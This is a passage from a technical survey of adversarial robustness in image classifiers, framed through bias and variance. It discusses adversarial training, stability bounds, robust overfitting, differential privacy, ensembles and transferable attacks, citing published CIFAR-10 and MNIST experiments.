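Variance shows a similar peak in ordinary training as the network gets wider. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* trained ResNet-34 networks on halves of CIFAR-10, with between 2 and 64 filters in the narrowest layers instead of the usual 16. As width increased, bias fell steadily, while variance rose and then fell. The same happened with other networks and on CIFAR-100, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

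A wider network can fit its training data more easily, while a larger attack radius in training makes fitting harder. This would explain why bias falls with width but rises with the radius, and why variance peaks in both cases. Neal and colleagues had earlier found that variance falls with width, which is consistent with the part of the width curve beyond the peak.

In a simple case, the paper derives the curve exactly. The network is linear, with d inputs and a first layer of p units whose weights are random and never trained. The data are noise-free and practically unlimited, and there is almost no regularization. With γ = p/d no larger than 1, and the mean squared answer equal to 1,

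bias = (1 − γ)² and variance = γ(1 − γ)

The random first layer passes on a share γ of the directions in which the input can vary. The trained layer can use only these directions, and a different seed would pass on different ones. The variance is therefore greatest when the first layer passes on half of the directions. For 100 inputs, the bias and variance are both 0.25 with 50 units in the first layer, while 75 units give a bias of 0.06 and a variance of 0.19.

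This variance comes entirely from the seed, because the data are unlimited. The network needs 100 units to fit the training set exactly, so the variance peaks at half the width needed for interpolation. In other simplified models, the peak lies at the interpolation threshold. The match that Yu and colleagues found between the peak and the threshold in their networks therefore needn't hold for every training procedure.

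### Attacked images give different curves

When Yu and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 networks at test time, the curves changed shape:

| Test images | Bias as the training radius grows | Variance as the training radius grows |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Rises | Rises, then falls |
| Strongly attacked | Falls | Falls |

The shapes changed gradually as the test attack became stronger. At every attack radius, adversarial variance was small compared with adversarial bias. Networks trained with randomized smoothing behaved similarly.

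Up to the robust interpolation threshold, a larger training radius makes these networks less vulnerable to strong attacks but makes their predictions on clean images depend more on the training data. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that either sensitivity causes the other.

Under a strong attack, networks without adversarial training have both the highest bias and the highest variance. One possible explanation for the high variance is that, although the attack defeats almost every network, the networks predict different wrong classes, as in the example with "dog" and "frog".

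*Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* tested 15 types of ordinary image corruption, such as blur and noise, and found that they also raise bias more than variance in networks without adversarial training. Yu and colleagues found that adversarial training with a small radius lowered both bias and variance on corrupted images. Bias rose again at larger radii, so training for strong attacks didn't give the best results on these images.

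### What the variance curve rules out

An explanation for the extra errors on clean images should predict that variance rises and then falls. Yu and colleagues tested several simplified accounts of adversarial training against this criterion.

The best-known account is the jagged-boundary argument. It is usually drawn as points in a plane, each surrounded by a small square that represents the attacker's reach, and the decision boundary has to bend around the squares. Yu and colleagues built this example with 20 training points in two classes, separated by a diagonal gap, and trained a network with three hidden layers of 100 units. Most of the boundaries avoided almost all the squares, but they differed greatly from one random sample to another. The variance rose steadily as the radius of the squares increased from 0 to 0.5.

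With 20 dimensions and 200 training points, the same example did produce a rise and fall in variance. The peak appeared in every test with ten or more dimensions and in none with five or fewer. The picture therefore fails because it has too few dimensions, and the idea of boxes around training points may still be useful.

Another experiment compared two ways of adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 training images. With fresh noise in every batch, as in randomized smoothing, variance rose and then fell as the noise level increased. With noise added only once, before training, both bias and variance kept rising. A network can memorize images with fixed noise as it would any others, but fresh noise changes each image every time it appears in training.

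The pattern can therefore occur without an attacker who adapts to the model. It can also occur with a linear model, since logistic regression shows the variance peak too. The cases that show the pattern all have high-dimensional inputs and perturbations that change during training or cover the whole neighbourhood of each example.

This test concerns why adversarial training increases errors on clean images, which is a narrower question than the original jagged-boundary idea addressed. It doesn't directly test why ordinary networks are vulnerable, and a network could have a jagged boundary even if its variance curve has a peak. But it does show that a two-dimensional drawing can be misleading about networks with thousands of inputs.

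### Which remedies reduce which term

If most of the error is bias, then even removing all the variance would leave most of the error in place. Yu and colleagues therefore asked which known improvements to adversarial training reduce the bias. They measured the effects on CIFAR-10:

| Remedy | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping after 100 passes instead of 200 | Slightly higher | Lower |
| Widening the network | Lower, but with little further gain beyond a certain width | Rises up to a width factor of 4, then changes little |
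| Starting from an adversarially pre-trained network | Lower | Little change |
| Adding unlabelled images | Lower | Lower |

The results for stopping and widening are for clean images. Early stopping reduced the total error when the training radius was small. (It is a common remedy for robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack gets worse late in training.)

Yu and colleagues trained networks with width factors from 1 to 20 at a perturbation radius of 8/255. Variance was highest at a factor of 4, where the network first became able to fit its attacked training images, and hardly changed after that. Bias fell over the whole range, though only slightly for the wider networks. These results support their practical conclusion that width alone is not an efficient way to reduce the remaining error. They also summarize widening as a remedy for variance rather than bias, but the results don't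 support a general claim that wider networks have lower variance.

The effects of pre-training and unlabelled images shown in the table held for both clean and attacked images, again at a radius of 8/255. Using the two together lowered the bias further. Yu and colleagues also suggested that deeper networks might help, because depth lowers bias in ordinary training while raising variance slightly. They did not test this under attack.

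### Later measurements and the choice of loss

*Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) later measured bias and variance for adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. Under attack, bias again accounted for most of the error and variance was low. On clean images, variance accounted for most of the error, whereas Yu and colleagues had found that bias did.

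The loss used in training may be part of the reason. In the later study, networks trained with cross-entropy at small radii had much higher bias and variance under attack than on clean images. With the same dataset and network, training with an alternative loss (RSL) gave low variance, and both bias and variance were almost the same with and without an attack.

The balance between bias and variance also depends on the loss used to measure error. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* usually found that bias dominated for squared error. With cross-entropy and only 10,000 training images, the error on clean images rose and then fell as the network became wider. Bias fell throughout, so variance must have caused the rise. The cross-entropy estimates also overstate bias and understate variance, so the true share of variance would be larger than estimated.

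Whether bias or variance dominates on clean images therefore depends on the loss, the amount of data and the network. The evidence that bias dominates under attack is stronger, because both sets of experiments showed it, but both used CIFAR-10.

### Adversarial variance in distillation

Variance can still matter when it separates a good training method from a bad one. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) used adversarial variance to investigate why some robust models are poor teachers. In distillation, a small "student" network learns to match the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". Adversarial distillation does this on attacked images to pass on the teacher's robustness.

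They measured variance with cross-entropy. Let ŷ be a student's output under an attack designed for that student, and let ȳ be the geometric mean of such outputs over training sets, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. Then

adversarial variance = E[KL(ȳ‖ŷ)]

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The values aren't comparable with variances in squared error. For each teacher, Lee and Chung split CIFAR-10 into two halves, trained a ResNet-18 student on each, and then repeated this with another random split, making four students in total.

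In a comparison of four teachers, the most robust teachers did not produce the most robust students. Accuracy is the share of test images classified correctly under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, with a radius of 8/255. The last column gives the difference between the student's best accuracy under PGD during training and its final accuracy.

| Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Student's adversarial variance | Loss of accuracy late in training (percentage points) |
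|---|---|---|---|
| 56.9% | 52.2% | 0.006 | 0.15 |
| 64.2% | 50.9% | 0.027 | 0.20 |
| 73.7% | 44.1% | 0.083 | 5.44 |
| 63.4% | 41.1% | 0.306 | 7.01 |

The students with the highest adversarial variance were the least robust and lost the most accuracy late in training. Teacher size can't explain this, because teachers with the same architecture produced students with very different robustness.

Lee and Chung attribute the problem to overconfident teachers. The two poor teachers remained almost certain of their answers on images altered to fool the student, so their outputs contained little information beyond the correct label. To test this, Lee and Chung made one good teacher's output more confident by gradually mixing in the correct label. The student's adversarial variance rose steadily as they did so. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between teachers, because the underlying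 teacher stayed the same.

The confidence is related to whether perturbations transfer from student to teacher. Lee and Chung count a training image as transferable if the student's perturbation affects the teacher much as one designed for the teacher would. The share of transferable images was 98% and 68% for the two good teachers but only 20% and 15% for the two poor ones. When they trained on all the data for 90 passes and then continued separately on each group of images, the non-transferable images led to much higher adversarial variance. But discarding those images didn't help. With the most robust teacher, only 4,839 of the 50,000 images were transferable, and a student trained on these alone had an accuracy of 44.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 44.4% for one trained on all the images.

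Their method therefore keeps all the images but gives more weight to those on which the teacher is uncertain under the student's attack. With the most robust teacher, adversarial variance fell from 0.083 to 0.039, and the loss of accuracy late in training fell from 5.44 to 0.93 points. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 44.4% to 50.3%, averaged over three seeds. The new method also builds on a different distillation technique from the baseline's, but that technique alone reached 44.9%, so it probably explains little of the improvement.

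Bias still made up most of the baseline student's error. With the most robust teacher, this student misclassified about 53% of test images under PGD. Each mistake adds at least log 2, or 0.69, to the cross-entropy, because the correct class can have a probability of at most one half. The average loss is therefore at least 0.37, and the variance of 0.083 is less than a quarter of that. This comparison is rough, since the students in the variance estimate had only half the training data. By the same calculation, variance could make up as much as three quarters of the loss for the student with a variance of 0.306, so bias may not dominate for every procedure, even under attack.

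## Does reducing one kind of sensitivity reduce the other?

Reducing one kind of sensitivity does not reliably reduce the other. Adversarial training makes a model less sensitive to its inputs, but often makes it depend more on its particular training examples. Differential privacy limits the influence of each training example, but the noise it adds can make a model easier to attack. More training data and early stopping can reduce both kinds of sensitivity.

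### Why adversarial training is less stable

Stability proofs for ordinary training compare two runs on datasets of n examples that differ in only one. In most steps, both runs use the same example. If the loss is convex and smooth, meaning that its gradient changes gradually with the weights, a small enough step on a shared example never moves the two sets of weights further apart. Only the differing example can do that, and it comes up about once in n steps. After T steps of size α, the distance between the two sets of weights is therefore at most proportional to LαT/n, where L is the limit on how steep the loss can be.

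This argument fails for adversarial training because the worst perturbation can change abruptly when the weights change slightly. Suppose a model with a single weight w must predict 1 from an input of 1, and an attacker can shift the input by 0.5. The attacker lowers the input to 0.5 if w is slightly positive and raises it to 1.5 if w is negative. As w increases through 0, the slope of the worst squared error jumps from about −3 to about −1.

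If two runs have weights of 0.001 and −0.001, one training step of size 0.01 on this example moves the weights to 0.011 and 0.029, nine times as far apart. Without the attacker, the same step would bring them slightly closer together.

Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, identify two common sources of such corners. The first is certain weight values, such as all zeros in linear regression, where the worst-case loss always has a corner. The second is a training example that the model already fits almost perfectly, because the attacker then has no preferred direction. In linear regression, maximum-norm attacks produce more corners than Euclidean ones because the loss has a corner wherever any single weight is zero.

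Xing and colleagues prove that for some losses, adversarial training adds a term proportional to α√T to the distance between the two runs. With n = 50,000 examples, T = 100,000 steps and a step size of α = 0.01, the usual term αT/n is 0.02 and the additional term is 3.2, ignoring constants. More data shrinks only the usual term. Taking n² steps of size n^(−3/2) would make both terms small, but for 50,000 examples that means 2.5 billion steps, which they call impractical.

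Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, object that the corresponding upper bound doesn't depend on the perturbation radius ε. As ε approaches zero, adversarial training becomes ordinary training, so the additional term should disappear. They show that the jumps in the gradient are no larger than 2L_zε, where L_z limits how fast the gradient with respect to the weights changes when the input changes. For a convex loss, the expected gap between error under attack on training data and on new data is then at most

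(2LL_zε + 2L²/n) × the sum of the step sizes

When ε = 0, this is Hardt and colleagues' bound for ordinary training. If L and L_z are both 1, ε is 8/255 and there are 50,000 examples, the first term in the brackets is about 1,600 times as large as the second.

The constant L_z connects the two sensitivities because it measures how much a small change in an input changes what the model learns from that input. Xiao and colleagues suggest lowering L_z with smoother losses or network components, which could make adversarial training more stable.

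These bounds describe the worst case. Uniform stability ignores which data are likely, as *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) points out, so real training may be much more stable than the bounds suggest. Xing and colleagues' bounds also limit the distance between weights, but two networks with very different weights can give the same answers.

Other papers describe the same problem or its source. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves that smoothness depends on the limits placed on the attacker, and *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) finds that the TRADES loss is non-smooth for the same reason as the standard adversarial loss. *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training* traces the instability to the attack. In a maximum-norm attack, PGD uses only the sign of each gradient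 value. If a pixel's gradient value is 0.0001 in one model and −0.0001 in another, almost identical model, PGD moves the pixel a full step in opposite directions. Replacing the sign function may not fix this, since the paper finds similar behaviour in a wide family of attacks like PGD.

Xing and colleagues propose adding a little random noise to the weights and training inputs at each step, so that training rarely lands on a corner. They tested this in a simulated linear regression with 1,000 examples by measuring how fast the gradient changed between steps. The noise reduced the 99.9th percentile of this measure from 323 to below 250. On CIFAR-10, both the noise and a more accurate attack during training narrowed the gap between training and test performance. Although adversarial training causes instability, reducing that instability can therefore improve its results on new data.

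### Robust overfitting

Robust overfitting is the clearest practical sign of this dependence on the training data. Late in adversarial training, error under attack keeps falling on the training images but rises on test images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found this on four datasets, including SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The table shows their results for maximum-norm attacks.

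| Dataset | Perturbation radius | Lowest test error under attack | Error at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The ImageNet figure is less certain, because the error varied by about 9 points over the last five passes. With Euclidean attacks, the increase was 1.2 to 5.7 points on the three smaller datasets and 31.8 points on ImageNet. The lowest errors are slight underestimates, since Rice and colleagues picked them using the test images, but this can hardly explain an 8-point difference on CIFAR-10.

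On CIFAR-10, the error was lowest shortly after pass 100, when the training schedule first reduced the step size. It rose afterwards, and neither smoother schedules nor changes to the size of the network prevented this. Smoother schedules also did worse at their best point, where their lowest error was higher. With early stopping, standard adversarial training matched TRADES, which had a reported error of 43.4%. TRADES also relied on early stopping, and when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end, its error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%.

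Neither penalties on large weights nor several ways of altering the training images did better than early stopping alone. Adding unlabelled images produced better networks at some points in training, but the results varied widely from one pass through the training data to the next.

Early stopping seems to reduce both sensitivities. It lowers error under attack, and in Yu and colleagues' experiments it also reduced variance across training sets, measured on clean images. In Lee and Chung's distillation experiments, the students whose accuracy under attack fell the most late in training also had the highest adversarial variance. This is some of the best evidence that the two sensitivities share a cause, which may be that the network fits its training examples too closely, but it doesn't show that one sensitivity causes the other.

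The stability bounds offer one explanation for robust overfitting. Longer training brings the weights closer to the best fit but also increases the bound on the gap between training and test error. In Xiao and colleagues' analysis, the best stopping time is proportional to 1/√(2LL_zε + 2L²/n). With the same numbers as before, this is about 40 times earlier than for ordinary training. When they trained networks with a fixed step size, accuracy under attack fell faster at larger radii, as the analysis predicts.

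### Can long training undo adversarial training?

*Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* (Fu and Wang, 2023) gives a different explanation, based on the neural tangent kernel. It covers extremely wide networks trained with squared error. In this setting, an attack multiplies the network's error on a training example by a factor c, so training corrects that error c times as fast. The factor is larger when the attack is stronger or when the untrained network's output is more sensitive to that input.

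Adversarial training therefore changes only how quickly the network fits each example. Suppose two examples don't affect each other, and the network fits the second three times as fast as the first. At time 0.5, it has closed 39% of the gap to the first answer and 78% of the gap to the second. At time 10, it has closed more than 99.99% of both. Any robustness that came from the difference in speed has disappeared, and the network makes the same predictions as one trained without attacks. Also assuming that perturbations are small, Fu and Wang prove that this happens for a whole dataset as training continues. In a similar setting, Hou and colleagues show that networks that fully fit noisy answers have a large error under attack.

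To test the theory, Fu and Wang took an infinitely wide network and directly adjusted how closely it fitted each training answer, choosing the adjustments by attacking a separate set of images. They used 12,000 CIFAR-10 images in total. For a five-layer fully connected network and an attack radius of 8/255, accuracy under attack rose from 4.7% to 21.9%, about the same as the 21.1% that ordinary-sized networks reached with adversarial training. Limiting how closely a network fits particular examples can therefore make it much more robust.

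The theory is less convincing as a full account of real networks. It replaces the usual attack with a search that follows the gradient of the loss from the original input. With squared error, this gradient is zero once the network fits the example exactly, so the search stays at the original input and the network trains on unperturbed examples. A real PGD attack often starts from a random nearby point, so it can still find a perturbation that raises the loss. This may be why real networks keep much of their robustness. At the end of training, Rice and colleagues' networks still classified nearly half of the attacked CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

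### What the gap between training and test error means

A large gap between training and test error shows that a model performs much better on its own training examples, but not that it is easy to attack. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove a result for regression that makes the difference clear. If the answers contain noise with variance σ², the model's training error without an attack is R and its slope is never more than L, then the gap under an attack of radius r is at least

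σ² − (√R + Lr)²

For example, if σ² is 0.25, R is 0.04 and Lr is 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. If the model is so flat that Lr is practically zero, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21. The guaranteed gap is larger for the flatter model because an attack hardly increases its training error, while its error on new data can't fall below σ². A model can therefore overfit considerably and still be insensitive to small changes in its inputs.

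The gap also matters for privacy. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular example was in the training set. Suppose a network resists perturbations on 90% of its training images and 50% of other images. An attacker who is given equal numbers of both, and guesses that an image was in the training set whenever the network resists, will be right 70% of the time. If the network classifies 100% of its clean training images and 94% of other clean images correctly, guessing that an image was in the training set whenever its clean version is classified correctly will be right only 53% of the time.

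*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) tested this risk on models trained with six defences. All six made it easier than ordinary training to infer whether an example was in the training data. The paper developed two inference methods for robust models and found that the risk depended on how well robustness carried over to new data, the perturbation limit and the model's capacity. The results suggest a trade-off, since the defences reduced input sensitivity but made the models reveal more about individual training examples. The results don't show how much removing one example would change the model's answers to other people's data, which is what matters if the model makes decisions about those people.

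### More data can reduce both

The trade-off is weaker when there is more training data. Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that, even in simple problems, robust learning can require much more labelled data than ordinary learning (cited in More et al.).

Suppose a classifier receives examples with 10,000 features each. Every feature is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5. To train, the classifier reverses the signs of all examples from the second class, then uses the average of all the examples as its weights. An attacker can change each feature by 0.5, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation.

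Trained on a single example, this classifier misclassifies fewer than 0.01% of ordinary inputs, but an attacker can fool it on more than 99.9% of them. With ten examples, the attacker succeeds on about 0.4%. Each weight equals 1 plus a random error with variance 25/n, where n is the number of training examples. These errors mostly cancel out on ordinary inputs, but the attacker can make them add up.

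In this problem, the variance of the weights across training sets directly causes the vulnerability, and more data reduces both. But even two classifiers trained on only one example each would give the same answer to almost every ordinary input, so comparing their answers would not reveal the vulnerability.

Real networks behave similarly. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, adding unlabelled images lowered both bias and variance. But as with the linear rules, more data removes only the part of the vulnerability that comes from the training sample.

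### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy approaches the problem from the other side, by limiting how much any one training example can affect the model. Let S and S′ be two datasets that differ in one example. A training procedure A is differentially private with budget κ if, for every set M of possible models,

P[A(S) is in M] ≤ e^κ × P[A(S′) is in M]

The probabilities are over the random choices made in training. Most papers write ε for the budget, but here ε is the perturbation radius. A smaller κ gives stronger privacy. Suppose κ = 0.1 and the procedure has a 10% chance of producing a model that rejects your loan application. Replacing one other person's data can then raise that chance to at most 11.1%. A common weaker version adds a small constant to the right-hand side, which allows for a small probability of failure.

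The usual way to train a private network changes each step of stochastic gradient descent:

1. Compute the gradient separately for each example in the batch.
2. Clip each gradient, which means shortening it to a length C if it is longer than that.
3. Add the clipped gradients together, along with random Gaussian noise proportional to C.
4. Divide by the batch size and use the result to update the weights.

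Clipping ensures that replacing one example changes the sum of the gradients by at most 2C, and the noise hides a change of that size. The noise can be larger than the sum itself. For example, with a batch of 500, a network with a million weights and noise with a standard deviation of C on each weight, the noise has a typical length of 1,000C, while the sum of the clipped gradients can't be longer than 500C.

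Differential privacy concerns only the training data, so it implies neither low input sensitivity nor low variance over seeds. The constant rule and the coin-toss procedure described earlier both ignore their data, so they are perfectly private, with κ = 0. But an attacker can easily change the constant rule's output, and the coin-toss procedure has the highest possible variance over seeds.

### Are private models easier to attack?

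Clipping and noise make it harder for a model to fit individual mislabelled examples, which should improve its robustness. But the noise can also leave random errors in the weights, and an attacker can exploit such errors, as in the classifier with one training example.

The same 10,000-input problem shows how large the second effect can be. The averaging classifier can be made private by clipping each training example to a length of 510, which hardly changes it, and adding Gaussian noise to each weight. The noise has a standard deviation of 1,020/n, which is the most that replacing one example can change the whole weight vector. This gives a privacy budget of about 4.4, with an allowance for failure of one in 100,000.

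| Training examples | Privacy noise | Error on ordinary inputs | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | No | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 300 | Yes | Almost 0% | 99% |
| 1,000 | Yes | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

With 300 examples, training the classifier privately makes it extremely vulnerable to adversarial inputs, with no visible loss of ordinary accuracy. This added vulnerability disappears with 1,000 examples and the same privacy guarantee, because each example has less influence and the procedure needs less noise to hide it. Whether privacy harms robustness can therefore depend on the amount of data as well as the privacy budget.

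Published experimental results on neural networks also conflict. Tursynbek and colleagues (2020) and Boenisch and colleagues (2021) reported that private models could be less robust than ordinary ones. Zhang and Bu (2022) argued that the result depends on the training settings. The averaging example shows that both conclusions can be correct, but it doesn't show which settings matter most in a deep network.

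Misleading gradients make such comparisons harder, because PGD can fail on a vulnerable model if the gradient it follows is zero or uninformative. For example, suppose a model outputs a score of 0.5 for the correct class, with zero as the decision boundary. Multiplying all its scores by 100 doesn't change its decisions, so the same perturbations still fool it. But the score is now 50, which corresponds to a probability so close to 1 that a computer may round it to exactly 1. The loss and its gradient can then both be zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow.

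Rice and colleagues note that many proposed defences relied on misleading gradients and failed against better attacks. Clipping and noise can change the scale of a model's scores, so the same PGD attack may work better or worse on a private model than on an ordinary one, even if both are equally vulnerable. A fair comparison should therefore also include attacks that don't use the model's own gradients, such as perturbations transferred from another model, and a check that PGD almost always succeeds when the radius is very large. If it doesn't, the attack is probably failing for technical reasons and the measured robustness is too high.

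## Does averaging several trained models protect against attacks?

Averaging several trained models protects against attacks only to the extent that the models have different weaknesses. Models trained for the same task share many of them, so an attacker who targets the whole ensemble usually still succeeds. Averaging over random noise is more useful, because it can come with a mathematical guarantee.

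### What averaging can remove

Averaging models removes variance and leaves bias, so we can use it to test whether variance causes vulnerability. If variance is the cause, a large ensemble should be much harder to attack than any of its members.

As described earlier, a model's gradient with respect to its input has a part that all retrained models share and a part that differs between them. Suppose the shared part has a squared length of 1. The individual parts are independent, average zero and have an expected squared length of 3. A single model's gradient then has a squared length of 4. When K models are averaged, the individual parts partly cancel out, and the squared length falls to

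1 + 3/K

For ten models, the squared length of the averaged gradient is 1.3. An attacker limited to perturbations of length ε could change a single model's output by 2ε, but can change the ensemble's by only 1.14ε. The perturbation must therefore be 1.75 times as long to have the same effect on the ensemble. Even an infinitely large ensemble would only double the required length compared with a single model. If all ten models had the same gradient, averaging would make no difference.

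The effect also depends on which models the attacker uses to compute the perturbation:

| Models used to compute the attack | Change in the output of the ten-model ensemble |
|---|---|
| One member | 0.65ε |
| Ten copies that the attacker trained separately | 0.88ε |
| All ten members | 1.14ε |

A test that attacks only one member would make the ensemble look much more robust than it is. Keeping the ensemble secret doesn't help much, because an attacker can train similar models and average out the differences between them.

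### How well attacks transfer between retrained models

How often adversarial images made for one model also fool another is a rough measure of how much the models' weaknesses overlap. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000 and trained networks on each. The researchers altered test images just enough to fool a network trained on the first half. A network of the same design trained on the second half had an error rate of 5.9% on these images, compared with 2.4% on images with random noise of about the same size. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations from 0.062 to 0.1 per pixel (root mean square), the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size.

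A third network had different layer sizes but was trained on the same half of the images as the first. The enlarged perturbations fooled it on 98% of the images. Networks trained on the same images seem to share more weaknesses, which suggests that some vulnerability comes from the training sample. But many attacks also transferred between networks with no training images in common.

Networks that differ only in their random seed are also often fooled by the same attacks. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different initial weights. PGD attacks with a radius of 8/255 made the target network choose a particular wrong class 99.6% of the time, and a newly trained network chose the same class 52.1% of the time. With a Euclidean radius of 2.5, the new network did so 82.5% of the time.

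The weakest attacks are more specific to one network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how much each successful attack moved the average output of four others trained from different seeds. They compared this shift with the typical difference in average output between unaltered images of the two classes. The table shows the share of successful attacks that moved the average by less than a tenth of that difference.

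| Attack radius | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Averaging might therefore stop many attacks at a radius of 1/255, but at 8/255 almost every attack also affects the other networks. (Moving their average by a tenth isn't always enough to change the answer.)

The last column shows results for sharpness-aware minimization, which lowers the worst loss that a small change in the weights could cause. This training removes many of the weaknesses specific to one network. It raised accuracy under the weakest attack from 66.5% to 79.1%, but at 8/255 accuracy was below 1% with or without it. Exploiting the weaknesses that networks share took a perturbation with an average Euclidean length of 0.38, again with or without sharpness-aware minimization, compared with 1.61 after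 adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore reduces the shared part of the vulnerability, which averaging can't do.

### Why models share weaknesses

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that models share weaknesses because they learn the same predictive but fragile patterns from the data. It defines a feature f as any function of the input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if E[y·f(x)] is positive, where the label y is +1 or −1, which means the feature helps predict the label. It is robustly useful if it still helps when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each input, and non-robust if it is useful but fails this test. A faint texture that is more common in photographs of cats than of dogs could be a non-robust feature.

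Training for accuracy rewards a model for using any predictive feature, including patterns that people can't see. To test whether attacks exploit such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the perturbed image "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
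4. Train a new network on these images and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

The new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly when the wrong classes were random, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new network should have learned nothing useful about real cats.

In a stricter version, each class always received the same wrong label, so every dog image might be labeled "cat". A network that relied on the visible dog would classify real dogs as cats. Accuracy was still 43.7%. Crawford and colleagues repeated both tests and obtained accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%.

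Two models trained on separate samples can learn the same fragile features because those features belong to the data. This would explain why so much vulnerability remains after averaging. Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on the version of the data with fixed wrong labels. Attacks on the original network transferred most often to the designs that learned most from this version.

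### Objections to this explanation

Nakkiran's main objection is that not all adversarial perturbations contain useful features. To show this, Nakkiran modified PGD to fool one network while ten others still classified the image correctly. The attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of the perturbations transferred to a newly trained network. In the stricter experiment, these images gave the new network only 2.5% accuracy on correctly labelled test images, compared with 23.7% for ordinary PGD. Networks therefore have many individual weaknesses as well as shared ones, and the choice of attack determines which ones appear in a test.

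A second example by Nakkiran uses data with no fragile features. The task is to distinguish black images from white ones with a little pixel noise. A simple rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a change of 0.01 altered almost every test prediction of a ResNet-18 that had fitted 10,000 examples, 10% of them mislabeled. Stopping after one pass over the data produced a robust network, so fitting the label noise creates the vulnerability in this case.

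Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all attacks exploit useful features. They also argued that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between those features and transfer, since the new network learned nothing useful from the attacks that didn't transfer.

Goh (2019) raised a different problem in *Robust Feature Leakage*. PGD may add faint traces of robust features, and the new network could learn from those. Goh estimated that such traces could explain at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random wrong labels. The stricter version is less open to this objection because the visible features point to the wrong class.

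Later papers disagree about how general these features are. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the account to medical images, while *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that the features are useful only for models that learn from labels. The members of an ensemble usually learn from the same labels, so this criticism gives no reason to expect them to share fewer weaknesses.

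### How ensemble defences have performed

The earliest test of an ordinary ensemble was discouraging. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve MNIST networks from different seeds and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method at a radius of 0.25. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of the attacked images when the attack targeted all twelve networks and 87.9% when it targeted only one. The small difference suggests that the networks shared most of their weaknesses, although the radius was large enough for even a weaker attack to succeed.

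Other defences train the members to differ, for example by penalizing similar gradients or similar wrong answers. In the gradient example, this would shrink the shared part. But such training can make the gradients misleading near the original input without removing the harmful perturbations further away. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues showed that stronger attacks could defeat an ensemble trained for diversity that had appeared robust in its original tests. Combining different defences isn't reliable either, as He and colleagues showed in 2017.

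A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution over weights and averages the predictions of many networks drawn from it. In 2024, Feng and colleagues found that even simple attacks defeated Bayesian networks trained with the best available methods, and they identified errors in earlier work that had reported robustness. Some researchers had argued that the harmful gradients would cancel out in the average, but drawing networks from a distribution doesn't remove a feature that nearly all of them use.

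Attackers can benefit from ensembles too. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, analyse attacks computed from several models and used against one that the attacker hasn't seen. They measure how far such an attack falls short of the most transferable one. For squared error, this shortfall is

L* − (f̄(x) − y)² − Var[f(x)]

Here L* is the highest average loss that any allowed perturbation could cause, x is the attacked input, y is the correct answer, and f̄ is the average output over all the models that training could produce. Yao and colleagues call the second term vulnerability and the third diversity. Together they are the bias–variance decomposition of the loss on one attacked input, and the attacker wants both to be large.

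The two terms conflict. In the earlier example of an attack that works on a share p of the models, the vulnerability is p² and the diversity is p(1 − p), so the most damaging attack, which works on every model (p = 1), leaves no variance.

Yao and colleagues advise attackers to use more models, make them more diverse, and simplify them if they overfit. Their experiments with 54 models support this. The formula alone doesn't prove that diversity helps, because L* is constant only if the range of possible models stays the same. One part of their upper bound on the shortfall shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N as the number of models, N, grows.

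### Certified protection from noisy copies

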